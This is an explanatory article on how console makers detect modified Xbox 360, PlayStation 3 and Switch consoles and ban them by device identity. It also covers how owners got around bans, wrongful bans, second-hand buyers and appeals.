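The disc checks failed because the questions had a limited number of answers, and people could copy them all. A secret key allows far too many possible questions for copying to work, because the device signs a fresh random number from the server each time. If the number is 128 bits long, there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possibilities. A person could record a billion correct signatures and still have practically no chance of receiving one of those numbers again, so *f* in the calculation above stays almost zero.

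An attacker then has to get the key itself, so the device must use the key without releasing it. Microsoft's *Introducing Windows Defender System Guard runtime attestation* (2018) describes how a protected area of a PC can sign reports with a private key that never leaves that area. Microsoft's earlier *Architecture for manufacturing authenticatable gaming systems* (Multerer and Chen, 2007) describes putting secrets into each console at the factory so that it can later authenticate itself to an online service. Nintendo installs certificates on the Switch at the factory for a similar purpose.

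A game disc can't use a key in this way because it only holds data and can't compute. Whatever a genuine drive can read from it, somebody else can eventually read too. The Xbox 360's disc drive could compute, and each drive had its own key, which the console used to recognize it. But hackers learned to read the memory that held the key. They could then copy the key into another drive's firmware, and the console would accept that drive as the original.

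Even a well-protected key proves only which device signed the message. An Xbox 360 with altered drive firmware was still a real Xbox 360, and any key in its main processor would have worked as usual. To check the console's state, Microsoft needed a part of it that it could still trust to inspect the rest. The main processor still ran only approved software after the drive's firmware was changed, so Microsoft could run the inspection there.

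### Programs sent to the console

Chen and colleagues preferred to send the console a small program instead of just a question. Microsoft writes these programs in advance, works out the correct result for each, and signs them with its private key. When a console tries to sign in, the server picks a program and its settings, such as which stretch of memory to examine. The console checks the signature with Microsoft's public key, runs the program and returns the result.

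The signature protects the owner, because only the signer can use this route to run a program on the console. It also helps detect tampering. If a genuine program fails the signature check, someone has probably replaced the public key, so the console reports the failure to the server, which treats it as a wrong answer.

Storing the calculation in the console and sending only the settings takes less data than sending the whole program, but hackers can study the stored code for as long as they like. By sending new programs, Microsoft could check places that nobody had thought to disguise. Chen and colleagues imagined introducing a new program for each day of the year and mixing it with the old ones, so that hackers could not predict which would come next.

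The inventors had in mind owners who fitted the original Xbox with an extra chip and a switch, and turned the chip off before going online. Such a console passes every test while the chip is off. The inventors expected a frequent player to forget the switch eventually, and a single mistake could lead to a permanent ban.

Independent researchers later confirmed that the Xbox 360 could run programs of this sort. Free60's hobbyist documentation page *HvxKeysExecute* describes a function that runs them at a privileged level. On ordinary consoles the function accepts only signed programs, and it plays a part in signing in to Xbox Live. icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* describes the programs as running in the hypervisor, the small program that supervises the console's operating system and has more power than anything else on the machine. Each usually did one job, such as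 updating or checking an encrypted security file. Microsoft could also use them to deliver checks for cheating over Xbox Live, and did so, but it is much less clear what the individual checks looked for.

One likely target was cheating during a match. A console checks a game file's signature when it loads the file, but a cheating program can later change the game's data in memory without altering the file on the disc. *In-play detection of altered game data* (Sabella, Khoo and colleagues, 2008), another Microsoft filing, proposes a test for this. The game's developers list data that should never change, such as the positions of walls or a player's maximum health. During play, Xbox Live sends a program that finds some of this data in memory and hashes it, turning a 5-kilobyte piece of a map, for example, into a 20-byte code. If the code is wrong, the service ends the session and may bar the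 player temporarily.

These memory tests would not have revealed altered drive firmware, because the changes were in the drive and the console's own memory still matched what Microsoft expected. A signed program could query the drive and time its replies, but the replies still came from the drive, so even the console's most privileged program could end up relying on altered firmware.

The memory tests were better suited to consoles with replaced system software. But the owner of such a console might control the level at which Microsoft's program was supposed to run, and could falsify its result. Chen and colleagues had noticed a related problem with discs, since a modified console could hash an exact copy on its hard drive instead of the disc. They proposed testing the console's software and the disc together, so that the test would detect the software needed to substitute the copy. This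 works only if some part of the console still reports the state of the software accurately.

According to Eaton's *How the Xbox 360 knows if your hard-drive is genuine*, owners who replaced the Xbox 360's system software gave up Xbox Live. Microsoft's tests may have been good at finding such consoles, but its regular updates could also have kept many of them off the service without detection. Owners had to install those updates to go online, and the updates closed some of the holes that made the replacement possible.

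### Patterns only the server could see

A message can look genuine until Microsoft compares it with messages from other consoles. The clearest example involves the Xbox 360's hard drives. At launch, Microsoft charged $99 for 20 gigabytes, while a PC owner could buy 80 gigabytes for $57.

Microsoft put a signed record on each official hard drive to stop owners from fitting cheaper ones. *Hard drive authentication* (Davis and Stirret, 2006), filed in 2005, describes the method. The record lists details such as the drive's serial number, model and capacity. The console compares these with the details the drive reports and rejects the drive if they differ. Only Microsoft can sign a new record, but people found that they could copy an official drive's record onto a cheaper drive and make that drive report matching details, so that it passed the console's check.

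But each official record was unique. Eaton found that consoles connected to Xbox Live periodically sent Microsoft the drive's serial number, model, firmware version and size as part of a security response. When Microsoft released a 500-gigabyte drive in 2014, someone quickly shared one drive's record online, and many owners copied it. Eaton reckons that Microsoft would have received the same drive identity from tens of thousands of consoles. Owners could move a drive between consoles, so a few consoles reporting the same one would be normal, but thousands reporting it at the same time could not all have the original.

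Microsoft could detect this only because the records had serial numbers. Davis and Stirret had also described a cheaper version, in which all drives of the same model would carry the same record. The console could still have checked that record, but thousands of matching reports would not have been evidence of modification, because unmodified consoles with the same drive model would have produced them too.

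An owner cannot easily defeat this kind of comparison by improving the modification. The modified drive already imitates a genuine one perfectly, but it can be detected because so many other drives present the same imitation. To avoid this, owners would have needed a different official record for each drive, each taken from a drive that somebody had bought.

However, Eaton found no evidence that Microsoft ever banned anyone for using a copied record, and does not explain why. Microsoft may have decided that using a cheap hard drive did not warrant a ban, since the drive did not let anyone pirate games or cheat. A ban could also have hit the innocent buyer of the official drive, who would have been sending the same identity as everyone who had copied it. The serial number alone could not show which of them had the real drive.

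The service could also detect a game being played before its release, however well the drive imitated a genuine disc. It has to identify the game to find opponents for a player, and it can check the date on its own clock. Gears of War 2 in 2008 and Modern Warfare 2 in 2009 both leaked before they went on sale, and many players assumed that early play had led to bans. There is no good evidence that Microsoft banned consoles for this, though it would have been an obvious thing to check.

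Playing a game before its release date is weaker evidence of a modified console than a copied drive identity, because some shops sell games early and reviewers get advance copies. A 2006 Slashdot argument about an owner who played a game a day early ended inconclusively for this reason. A maker could reasonably use early play to choose which consoles to test more closely, but if it banned people for early play alone, it would ban some wrongly.

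### Why makers keep quiet and ban in batches

Hackers can use an immediate ban to work out what the maker has detected. They can change one thing in their firmware, sign in, and see whether the console stays connected. A ban costs them a console, but they can share what they learn with everyone. In May 2007, owners of modified consoles got an error code when they signed in, compared their drives and firmware versions on forums, and had new firmware within two weeks.

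If the maker instead records the failures and bans all the consoles months later, owners can't easily tell how they were detected. It might have been a particular disc, an old version of the firmware or a game played too early. Meanwhile, more people install the same flawed modification, and the maker catches them all at once. Refusing to explain the bans, as Microsoft did in 2009, also makes it harder for owners to work out the cause.

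Waiting can also improve the evidence. The maker can require several failures before it acts, so that one dropped connection or scratched disc does not lead to a ban. Some patterns also take time to emerge, such as thousands of consoles that appear to share one hard drive. A large wave of bans also gets more publicity than bans issued steadily in small numbers.

These reasons are mostly inferences, because Microsoft does not appear to have explained why its bans came in waves. In their filing, Chen and colleagues preferred to disconnect a modified console at once and refuse it from then on. They mentioned recording failures for a while only as an alternative, to find out how many modified consoles were on the network. They also suggested first warning owners, who could then restore their consoles and keep playing.

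Delaying bans works best when hackers can't observe the test, as with comparisons made on the server. It helped much less with disc tests, because Microsoft had to send the questions to the drive, which the hackers controlled. They could record a new question the day it arrived, without waiting for anyone to be banned. This helps explain why pirates kept up with AP2.5 even though a failed check only flagged the console and the ban came later.

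Waiting also harms other players, because people the maker has already identified as cheats can keep playing against them until the next wave. Secrecy makes errors harder to find, because wrongly banned owners can't point to a mistake in a test the maker won't describe. In 2011, after Microsoft admitted that faulty detection had led to wrongful bans, GamesIndustry.biz questioned whether hidden checks were worth pursuing. It suggested that Microsoft might have to accept piracy on the Xbox 360 and concentrate on keeping altered games out of online matches.

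## Identifying a console and shutting it out

Once a maker decides that a console is modified, the maker has to recognize that console when it reconnects. A denylist achieves little if the owner can change the console's identifier, and it can block a stranger's console if the owner can copy that console's identifier. A console ban therefore depends on an identity that the console can prove and that its owner can't easily change.

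### How a console proves which unit it is

A console needs a secret as well as a serial number to prove its identity, because anyone who has read the serial number can send it. *Multiple user authentication for online console-based gaming*, a Microsoft patent filing that goes back to March 2001, describes how the factory could put both an identifier and a secret into every machine. The identifier might be a serial number or the number of the hard disk, and need not be secret. The secret is something hard to guess and hard to read, such as a number inside the processor. The factory records each pair in a database, which it passes to the online service.

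When the console first goes online, the server looks up its name and checks that the secret belongs to it. To avoid sending the secret, the console can use it to encrypt the current time, and the server can check the result with its own copy of the secret. The server then creates an account for the machine, with a new identity and a random key, or returns the old account if the machine already has one. This helps with bans because an owner who erased a banned console and started again would get the same identity back.

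The inventors worried that people would write PC programs that pretended to be consoles. They preferred a different secret for each machine, because an attacker who extracted one secret could create only one fake account. If a batch of consoles shared a secret, extracting it from one console would compromise them all.

The real Xbox Live seems to have worked in much the same way. *User:Master-bob/MACS*, a page of notes by the hobbyist Master-bob, describes a server that each original Xbox contacted only once, when it first went online. The console logged in with its serial number as the user name and a key stored in the console as the password, and it received a machine account named after its serial number. Master-bob presumes that Microsoft used this server to keep banned consoles out. If consoles contacted it only once, Microsoft must also have had another way to turn away those that already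 had accounts.

According to XboxDevWiki's *Xbox Live*, the console always sent its machine account when signing in. With that account alone, it could only create a user account, and every other service required both accounts. *Xbox Live Architecture and Technology*, published by Directions on Microsoft in 2002, some months before the service opened, describes the same order, in which the console authenticates first and the user second. Because each sign-in involved two identities, Microsoft could refuse either one at any sign-in, and in 2009 it refused the machine accounts of modified consoles.

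The 2001 filing also proposed combining these identities in a single ticket. The server would issue a ticket naming the console, the game and up to four players, and encrypt it with a key that the console did not have. The console could pass the ticket to a game server but could not decrypt it or change the names inside. A banned player could not appear on the ticket under a friend's identity without the friend's key.

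Microsoft protected the console's secret more carefully on the Xbox 360. The original Xbox kept its online key encrypted in a separate memory chip. Free60's *Understanding the Xbox 360's Fusesets* describes 768 microscopic fuses inside the Xbox 360's processor, each of which the console can burn once to record a bit permanently. Some of these fuses hold a key that differs between consoles. The console uses this key to encrypt its "key vault", a block of data in ordinary storage that holds its other secrets.

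The vault includes a device certificate, a signed record that the console uses with a secret key to prove its identity. The hobbyist page *Console Security Certificate* says the certificate includes a public key, a signature and a five-byte console ID. Five bytes allow about 1.1 trillion IDs, so Microsoft had no need to reuse any.

Its competitors had similar arrangements. *Identifying a Game Console Vulnerability and Potential Exploitation for eBusiness Attacks* (Cusack and Robinson, 2014) reports that the Wii had a small write-once memory chip and that the PlayStation 3 derived a series of keys from a root key unique to the console. One of the derived keys decrypted the console's ID. The paper presents these identifiers as protection against copying and unauthorized programs, but a maker that can tell its consoles apart can also ban individual ones.

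### What changed between the 3DS and the Switch

The Nintendo 3DS had several identifiers. *Opening Up CARDBOARD* (Lu, 2015), an analysis of how owners transfer their data to a new handheld, mentions a serial number, certificates, a console ID and an account ID. But according to SciresM's June 2018 analysis of the Switch, quoted by TorrentFreak, Nintendo could tell which Switch had made a given request, "unlike the 3DS".

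These accounts are compatible. A device can have many identifiers without having to prove any of them each time it contacts a server. If it only reports an identifier, altered software can report a different one, so a banned 3DS could return under another identity. There is no good count of how many did.

Nintendo's 3DS bans also took away less than its later ones. Nintendo told Kotaku that one wave targeted people who had modified their systems or played unauthorized versions of games. Those owners got an error code when they opened their friends lists. The bans applied to the handheld, not the user's Nintendo ID, according to COGconnected's *Nintendo 3DS Users Suddenly Noticed Their Online Features Disabled*. They blocked online multiplayer, but owners could still buy games from the eShop, Nintendo's digital store.

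Every request to Nintendo's servers requires the Switch's factory-installed certificate, which is stored in TrustZone, a protected part of the processor. An owner who wants a new identity therefore can't make up a number and needs the certificate and secret key of another Switch. The unpatchable flaw in early units may make those secrets easier to get, but each certificate still comes from a real console, and Nintendo can ban that console too.

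Nintendo brought part of the Switch's system to the older 3DS in an update on July 30, 2018, which it described as an improvement in stability. TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Brings Killer Switch Anti-Piracy Protection to 3DS* (2018) reported SciresM's finding that the handheld now sent Nintendo an encrypted copy of the purchase record for the game in use, which Nintendo could use to tell pirates from buyers. The update made copied games easier to detect, but it didn't necessarily make a ban harder to escape, because an update can't put a new factory secret into a handheld that somebody already owns and controls.

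### Signing in on the Switch

SciresM described the Switch's sign-in as four steps, which Thumbsticks listed. In the first, the console only checks that it has an internet connection. The other three are authorizations, and Nintendo can refuse any of them.

The second step is device authorization. The console identifies itself with its certificate and requests a token, a short signed statement that it can present to other servers. Nintendo doesn't issue a token to a banned console, so the sign-in fails no matter who is using it.

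In the third step, Nintendo authorizes the account of the person signing in. A person with a banned account would fail this step on any Switch.

The fourth step is specific to the game. The console presents its device token and evidence that it may use the game, and requests a second token. Game servers require this second token, according to Pretendo Network's unofficial documentation of Nintendo's servers. The token lasts 24 hours, so a newly banned console might keep a valid one for up to a day, unless the game server checks again, but it could not get another.

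For a downloaded game, the evidence is a ticket, Nintendo's signed record of the purchase. It contains the IDs of the console and the account used to buy the game. GamesIndustry.biz's *New security measure from Nintendo 'perfectly prevents' digital piracy on the Switch* quotes SciresM's explanation that Nintendo can compare both IDs with those of the console and account signing in.

Suppose Alice buys a game and Bob copies it to his own Switch, along with its ticket. If Bob's console sends the ticket unchanged, the device ID won't match the certificate his console has just used to identify itself, and the account won't match either. If Bob edits the ticket to list his own console and account, Nintendo's signature will no longer be valid, and he can't produce a new one without Nintendo's private key. His console could report that it has no ticket, but Pretendo Network warns that this leads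 to a ban, because on an ordinary Switch it happens only with a game installed by unofficial means. To pass, Bob would have to sign in as Alice from a device that could prove it was Alice's console.

SciresM called this perfect detection. The data would let Nintendo achieve it, but SciresM had studied the console's side of the exchange, which does not show how Nintendo's servers use the data. A maker can hold conclusive evidence and choose not to act on it, as Microsoft apparently did with copied hard-drive records.

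Nintendo can't tie a cartridge to one account in the same way, because owners lend and sell their cartridges. Instead, Nintendo signs a unique certificate for each cartridge. A pirate can't invent a valid certificate and has to copy one from a genuine cartridge. The copy passes the signature check because it is identical to the original.

A copied card certificate can be detected because more than one console uses it. Eaton described the same weakness in the Xbox 360's copied hard-drive records, but the evidence is clearer with cartridges, since one card can't be in two consoles at once. Suppose *n* consoles use the same card certificate, and each is online with it a fraction *p* of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are online at a given moment is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> − *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − 1</sup>. If each is online for a little over an hour a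 day, *p* is 0.05. Two consoles then overlap only 0.25% of the time, or almost two hours a month. With 20 consoles there is an overlap about 26% of the time, and with 100 about 96%. Real players would overlap more, because they tend to play in the evenings and at weekends.

A copy that thousands of people download is therefore useless for online play. A private copy is much safer, because if someone copies a card and then stops using the original, *n* is 1 and Nintendo has nothing to compare. Nintendo has other clues, such as the account a card is linked to when its owner claims loyalty points, but a change of account can also mean that the owner sold the card.

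Nintendo began acting on cartridge certificates almost immediately. Team-Xecuter's commercial hack for the Switch launched on June 18, 2018, and two days later SciresM reported a specific error for a card with a banned certificate, according to CGMagazine (2018). The error is direct evidence that Nintendo was using at least one of the checks SciresM had described.

Later versions of the Switch's software added a test that a stored certificate alone can't pass. According to Pretendo Network's notes, the server now sends a challenge, and the console has to return a reply showing that the card is in the slot. Nintendo evidently did not want to rely only on waiting for two copies of a certificate to appear. It has since redesigned the challenge. The notes don't give a reason, and their writer says they have "no idea" how the console works out the reply.

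### How much to shut out

The narrowest ban covers one cartridge. Nintendo refuses the cartridge's certificate online, whichever console it is in, but the console can still use other games. This suits cases where Nintendo knows that copies exist but not who made them. It also makes the genuine cartridge useless online, since it has the same certificate as the copies.

The next levels are the account ban and the console ban, and it can be hard to tell from outside which one Nintendo has imposed. When the first bans for hacked Switches appeared in May 2018, TechRadar (2018) concluded that one of them applied to an account, because the error had appeared on an unmodified console. But the error message said that Nintendo had restricted online services "on this console", the same wording Nintendo now uses for console bans. This makes TechRadar's explanation doubtful, but it doesn't explain why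 an unmodified console received the message.

The screen also describes online services as "currently restricted", although the ban is permanent according to *Error Code*, Nintendo's support page for that message. The page lists fraudulent transactions and breaches of the community guidelines among the possible grounds, so a banned Switch, like an Xbox 360 banned in 2009, may never have been modified.

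A maker could go further and disable the console. Nintendo claimed the right to do so in a revised user agreement in May 2025, shortly before it released the Switch 2. Under the clause, quoted in *Pirating games on your Nintendo Switch?* (Morris, 2025), Nintendo may make a device "permanently unusable in whole or in part" if the user gets around the protections of its account services.

"In part" could cover an ordinary console ban, which already makes some of the machine's functions unusable, so the clause might have been meant to protect Nintendo's existing practice from legal challenge as much as to prepare for a harsher one. Nintendo did not explain how it would disable a console. Morris suggested that Nintendo could include code in a system update to look for unauthorized copies. If Nintendo also used an update to disable consoles, it could reach only those that still went online or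 installed updates, and owners who mainly play pirated games offline could avoid doing either.

Microsoft had already done something similar with the Xbox 360 when Morris described remote disabling as a new approach. Tom's Hardware (2025) reported on a repairer who had come across a console from a rental program, which Microsoft had locked over unpaid bills. There was no suggestion that the renter had modified it. The lock was a mark in the console's key vault, and it appeared to stop the machine from running even a trial version of a game. Microsoft later closed the program and wrote off the locked consoles, and the latest system update ignores the mark. A maker can therefore disable a console it no longer has, and can reverse that decision years later.

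### The Switch 2 bans of June 2025

Owners began to report bans less than two weeks after the Switch 2 went on sale. They had been using the MIG, a flash cart for the original Switch that had just received firmware to make it work on the new console. Tom's Hardware's *After just 12 days, Nintendo is already nuking Switch 2 console accounts* (2025) collected reports from X and Reddit. According to the article, Nintendo had banned the consoles and the owners' accounts were reportedly unaffected, so the headline is misleading.

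On the banned consoles, users could no longer play online, use the eShop, watch YouTube or save games to Nintendo's servers, but they could still play games offline. Tom's Hardware thought the consoles could probably still receive system updates, but did not have enough confirmed cases to be sure.

A ban on a Switch 2 can also affect games that the owner bought in a shop. Some come on a game-key card, a cartridge that holds permission to download the game but not the game itself. During a round of bans that support staff blamed on a server error, banned consoles could not install games from these cards or access eShop purchases, according to Notebookcheck's *Nintendo bans Switch 2 consoles despite owners avoiding pirated games*. A banned Xbox 360 could still play all of its owner's genuine discs, but a Switch 2 owner whose games are on game-key cards may have nothing new to play after a ban.

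In June 2025, Nintendo cut consoles off from its services. It has also reserved the power to disable consoles outright, but none of the reports describes it doing so. One Tom's Hardware reader argued that the ban amounted to disabling a console, because without updates and downloads it would gradually become useless. Another, replying to the headline, correctly pointed out that the consoles still worked.

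Nintendo could have banned only the certificates that the MIG was presenting, but this would have had little effect on owners, who could load another game onto the cart. It could not ban the cart itself, because the cart has no identity of its own on Nintendo's network. Nintendo therefore banned the console, the only part of the setup that owners could not replace cheaply, at $449.

It is not clear how Nintendo detected the MIG. Tom's Hardware pointed to duplicate cartridge identifiers, which would explain bans for games that many people had downloaded. Some owners insisted that they had loaded only copies of their own cartridges. If that is true and the originals were not in use elsewhere, Nintendo must also have been detecting something about the MIG or its behavior.

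### Consoles that took on another identity

Owners of banned Xbox 360s soon looked for ways to give their consoles a different identity. A week after Modern Warfare 2 came out, Hackaday (2009) wrote that owners might be able to revive a banned console if they had a second, unbanned console, the banned console's processor key, and a suitable version of its system software, but doubted that many people had all three.

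A reader's comment under Tom's Guide's *Fix Arrives for Banned Xbox 360 Consoles*, quoting a site for Xbox hobbyists, explained why the fix needed a second, unbanned console. The fix copied the contents of that console's key vault, including the certificate and private keys, to the banned console, which Xbox Live then identified as the unbanned one. The comment added that people had long known about the method and compared it to a similar exchange of data on the original Xbox. The method was beyond the average owner because the vault was encrypted with a key inside the processor.

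The method did not create new identities, so each banned console that returned had to take the identity of another. The other console then had to stay offline, because Microsoft could detect two consoles using the same certificate. But a broken Xbox 360 could supply an identity without ever going online again, leaving Microsoft no duplicate to detect. The owner of a banned console could then return by buying a broken one and doing some difficult work, instead of buying a new console as Microsoft had intended.

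In February 2011 Sony announced that it would permanently cut off people who had hacked their PlayStation 3 consoles. A week later, hackers could reportedly lift their own bans, and could ban someone else if they knew the unique ID of that person's console. Engadget's *PlayStation hackers reportedly able to unban selves, ban others, turn tables* (2011) gave no details of the procedure, only a guess that it consisted of putting a good ID on a banned console.

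If that guess is right, one weakness explains both abilities. A hacker who uses a stranger's ID gets back online, and when Sony next detects the hacked console, it bans the stranger. A secret key should prevent this, because the hacker would need the key as well as the ID. The reports mention only the ID, which suggests that Sony's service was not demanding adequate proof, or that hacked consoles could supply the proof too. But the reports were second-hand, and nobody had described the method.

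People later bought and sold console IDs. An anonymous contributor to PSDevWiki, a site for PlayStation hobbyists, claimed that Sony's October 2012 firmware had a hidden feature for recognizing IDs bought from other people, and predicted that all such IDs would soon be useless. The contributor offered no evidence for the prediction, and a later episode gives some reason to doubt it.

In the spring of 2021, a YouTuber found PS3 console IDs unprotected on the internet, according to Slashdot's *Is a Sony PS3 Leak Now Leading To Banned Consoles?*, which relayed a report by the security news site Threatpost. Some weeks later, owners complained that they could not sign in. Threatpost believed that attackers were using the IDs and getting the real owners banned, but Sony did not confirm this. At least some of the trouble may have had nothing to do with the leak, because one owner got back in after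 turning on two-factor authentication, which protects an account and should have made no difference to a ban on a console's ID.

### The readmissions of April 2011

A sound console identity does not help if the service fails to check it against the denylist. On April 28, 2011, SiliconANGLE's *Banned XBox’ers Allowed Back onto XBox Live* reported that some banned Xbox 360s could connect again after their owners installed a system update. The update file had appeared on a forum for FortressCraft, an Xbox Live game, where an administrator said users only had to copy it to a USB stick and restart the console. The update did not appear to involve a second console or anyone else's certificate.

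The consoles presumably still had the identities that Microsoft had banned. Most likely, the new software signed in by a route on which Microsoft's servers were not yet applying the denylist. The console might also have been at fault. Hobbyists had found in 2009 that a banned Xbox 360 kept its own record of the ban, which the new software might have ignored, but the servers should have refused the console anyway. SiliconANGLE gave no explanation and did not say how many owners had got back in.

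Microsoft soon closed the gap, according to another site that SiliconANGLE cited, which took this as a sign that the readmissions had been a mistake. Microsoft could do this without detecting the readmitted consoles again, because they were still on its list under their own identifiers. A console using another console's key vault was not on the list, so Microsoft would have had to detect it again.

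## Mistaken bans, second-hand buyers and legal challenges

A console ban can penalize the wrong person in three ways. The test may flag a console that nobody has modified. It may correctly flag a console or cartridge even though the owner was neither pirating nor cheating. Because the ban stays with the machine, it may also affect someone who bought the console later. A more accurate test would help only in the first case.

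### Unmodified consoles

In September 2011 Microsoft admitted that it had banned some unmodified consoles. Stephen Toulouse, then head of policy and enforcement for Xbox Live, wrote in *A Guest Post from Stepto Regarding Console Suspensions* that a software fault had led to wrongful bans between August 29 and September 9. He said his team normally reviewed a lot of data before banning a console, but in rare cases also relied on software running on the Xbox itself. That software had flagged the unmodified consoles, and Microsoft stopped using it.

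Microsoft reversed the bans and gave the main account holder on each console three months of Xbox Live's paid subscription and 1,600 Microsoft Points, the service's currency. The points were worth $20, according to Engadget's *Microsoft reversing recent Xbox Live bans caused by software error*. Owners did not have to apply and could try connecting to see whether Microsoft had included them.

Toulouse gave no number. He wrote of "a handful" of consoles but also of "a very small percentage of users", and 0.1% of a service with 20 million members would be 20,000 people. He said that Microsoft knew exactly which consoles were affected. The company could easily have listed every console the software had flagged, but working out which of those were unmodified would have been harder, so it may have readmitted some modified consoles too. He would not say what the software checked for, so it is unclear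 whether the fault involved the AP2.5 disc checks.

The Switch 2 bans of September 2026 are less well documented. Owners began reporting them on Saturday, September 5, and many said they had never used pirated games. Notebookcheck reported that one owner had bought the console two days earlier from Yodobashi Camera, a large Japanese retailer, and that a support agent blamed illegal software. At least 150 people complained on the Chinese app RedNote, and other reports came from Indonesia, Europe and the United States. Edwards (2026), in *Switch 2 Owners Are Getting Banned, and Nintendo Isn’t Saying Why*, noted that such posts are a poor measure of how many consoles were affected.

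Some owners suspected that the bans were caused by subscription codes from unofficial sellers, which can turn out to be stolen. Others wondered whether Nintendo's detection of flash carts had begun to flag ordinary consoles. Edwards thought neither theory explained why the bans had occurred in so many countries within a couple of days.

By the end of the weekend, some of the consoles were working again. GamesRadar+'s *Sudden wave of Switch 2 online bans* described an owner who called customer service twice. On the second call, the agent acknowledged a server problem and said Nintendo was rolling out changes. The owner restarted the console, and the ban was gone.

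Nintendo's regional offices came closest to confirming this. The Chinese technology site 快科技 published an email (*任天堂香港求原谅！回应NS2误封风波*, 2026) in which Nintendo's Hong Kong office told an owner to restart the console, update it and reconnect. The office apologized for the inconvenience but did not admit a mistake. Nintendo's Korean office had reportedly told another customer of a temporary system fault. Headquarters had made no public statement by September 7, and does not appear to have made one since.

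A server error is the most likely explanation. Restarting a console can't undo a ban that Nintendo still enforces, because its servers would refuse the console again. The advice makes sense only if Nintendo had already changed something on its side. If so, the consoles may never have failed a test, since a faulty server could have refused them without one. In April 2011 Microsoft's servers seem to have had the opposite fault, letting in consoles that were on the denylist.

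### Why a small error rate matters

A false positive is an unmodified or properly used device that a test flags as modified. Even a low false-positive rate can lead to many wrongful bans, because most consoles on the service are unmodified.

Suppose a service has 20 million consoles, 500,000 of them modified. The maker's test detects 90% of the modified consoles and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The maker then bans 450,000 modified consoles and 19,500 unmodified ones, so about 4% of its bans are wrong.

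If only 50,000 consoles are modified, the same test leads to 45,000 correct bans and 19,950 wrong ones, so about 31% of the bans are wrong even though the test is as accurate as before. With fewer than about 22,000 modified consoles, most bans would be wrong.

In general, if a fraction *m* of consoles is modified, and the test flags a fraction *d* of those and a fraction *e* of the unmodified ones, then the share of bans that are wrong is *e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + *dm*]. A maker can estimate *d* by testing consoles it has modified itself. To estimate *e*, it has to know which flagged consoles were unmodified, and it can't inspect most of them. No maker has published either figure, so the numbers above are only an illustration.

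The two examples could also describe successive ban waves on the same service. The first wave would leave about 50,000 modified consoles undetected. If the maker ran the test again and it wrongly flagged a different 0.1% of the unmodified consoles, almost a third of the bans in the second wave would be mistakes. The maker should therefore trust the test less after banning most of the modified consoles.

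Frequent testing has a similar effect. If the maker tested every console once a month and the errors were independent, about 1.2% of unmodified consoles would fail at least once in a year. That is roughly 233,000 consoles, nearly half the number of modified consoles in the first example.

If errors were independent, requiring two failures before a ban would wrongly flag only about 20 unmodified consoles in the first example and still detect 405,000 modified ones. But errors often aren't independent. A console with an unusual disc drive might fail every time, and a bug in the test itself could flag the same consoles repeatedly. Toulouse's account suggests the test had such a bug in 2011.

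### Owners who were not pirating

Some of the owners Nintendo banned in June 2025 for using the MIG flash cart said they had played only games they owned. This is plausible, because even someone who buys every game may find it convenient to load several onto the cart and leave it in the console, as Notebookcheck explained. Android Authority's *Nintendo is banning Switch 2 users for piracy* (2025) described a banned owner, SwitchTools, who posted a photograph of a stack of games with a handwritten note. The photograph is evidence that SwitchTools had the games, but not of what was on the cart.

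According to Android Authority, people could generally use the MIG cart for their own games on the original Switch without a ban, because no other console was presenting the same certificate. On the Switch 2, inserting the cart and trying to load a game could reportedly lead to a ban, even if the game did not start.

If these reports are right, Nintendo's detection worked as intended. Its user agreement forbids using any hardware to get around its protections, even if the user has paid for the game. This broad rule is practical because a copy of an owner's cartridge looks the same online as a copy of one borrowed from a friend, but it also means Nintendo punishes people who have cost it nothing.

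Buyers of used games have a better case. MeinMMO's *Nintendo bans owner of a Switch 2 for buying used games* describes an owner who was banned without a warning or a direct explanation. This probably happened because someone had copied the cartridges before selling them, so the buyer's genuine cards had the same certificates as the copies. Nintendo lifted the ban after the owner sent evidence of the purchase.

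A console can also be banned after a repair. When Ann Talyancich's Xbox 360 stopped reading discs, she paid a local repairman to install a new drive. In April 2011 she bought a year's subscription to Xbox Live, and about a month later an update shut her console out. She sued Microsoft in 2012. *Xbox LIVE Breach of Contract Class Action Lawsuit* (Mirando and Pierce, 2012) summarizes her claim that the ban was a reprisal for the repair.

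This is only her account, but a repair could look like piracy. To make the console accept a new drive, a repairman had to copy the old drive's key into it, as pirates also did. The repairman might also have installed altered firmware without telling her. The Xbox Live terms that EFF quoted in 2009 listed "unauthorized repairs" among the forbidden modifications, so Microsoft could have banned her console even if it knew she had never copied a game.

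### People who buy a banned console

After Microsoft banned consoles in November 2009, some owners who sold theirs disclosed the ban in their listings, and their buyers presumably paid less. Buyers whose sellers did not mention a ban risked unknowingly buying a banned console.

A console bought from a large shop can also turn out to be banned. Dexerto's *Man buys used Switch 2 only to realize Nintendo bricked the console* describes a buyer who found a Switch 2 at Walmart that another customer had returned. Everything looked new except for a used download code for Mario Kart World, but the ban message appeared when he finished setting up the console. The previous customer had presumably got a refund.

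BGR's *Nintendo Switch 2 Bans* advises buyers to look for the error code before they pay. They can do this in a seller's home, where they can connect the console to the internet, but it is harder at a shop counter. The check also can't reveal a future ban. If a maker records failures and bans consoles months later, a console can work perfectly on the day of the sale and then lose its online service because of what the previous owner did.

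The maker could avoid this by banning the previous owner's account instead of the console, but the previous owner could open a new account and keep using the modified machine. The maker could also readmit a console after checking that it had a new owner and no longer showed signs of modification. But anyone can claim to be a new owner, and a receipt from a private sale is easy to fake. Edwards warned that second-hand buyers have the least paperwork to support their case.

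### Appeals

Toulouse wrote that Microsoft tried to be "conservative" with console bans, and he told Engadget that this was why appeals had been so strict. A company that is confident in its bans sees little need to review them, but without reviews it may not find out that some are wrong. In 2011 Microsoft investigated only after customers complained, although its ban message had told owners that there was no recourse. Toulouse accepted that the process needed to change and promised to make it more transparent.

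He would not describe the faulty test, because "entire internet forums" were studying Microsoft's statements for ways around detection. That is a good reason to keep a test secret, but Microsoft could still have had a second person review the evidence without showing it to the owner. Nintendo has reversed individual bans without explaining how its detection works. Besides the buyer of used games, it agreed to help an owner whose console it had banned after the owner's sister changed her username to "Twink Link". According to BGR, Nintendo called that ban an accident and said the name was not the cause.

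A better argument against easy appeals is that guilty owners would use them too. In the first example above, 450,000 of the 469,500 banned owners had modified consoles. If all the banned owners appealed, and the maker readmitted everyone it had wrongly banned along with 5% of the others, it would let in 19,500 unmodified consoles and 22,500 modified ones. Even so, the maker could test the modified consoles again later, whereas an innocent owner can't regain access without an appeal. The maker could also limit appeals to people with some evidence, such as a receipt for a used game.

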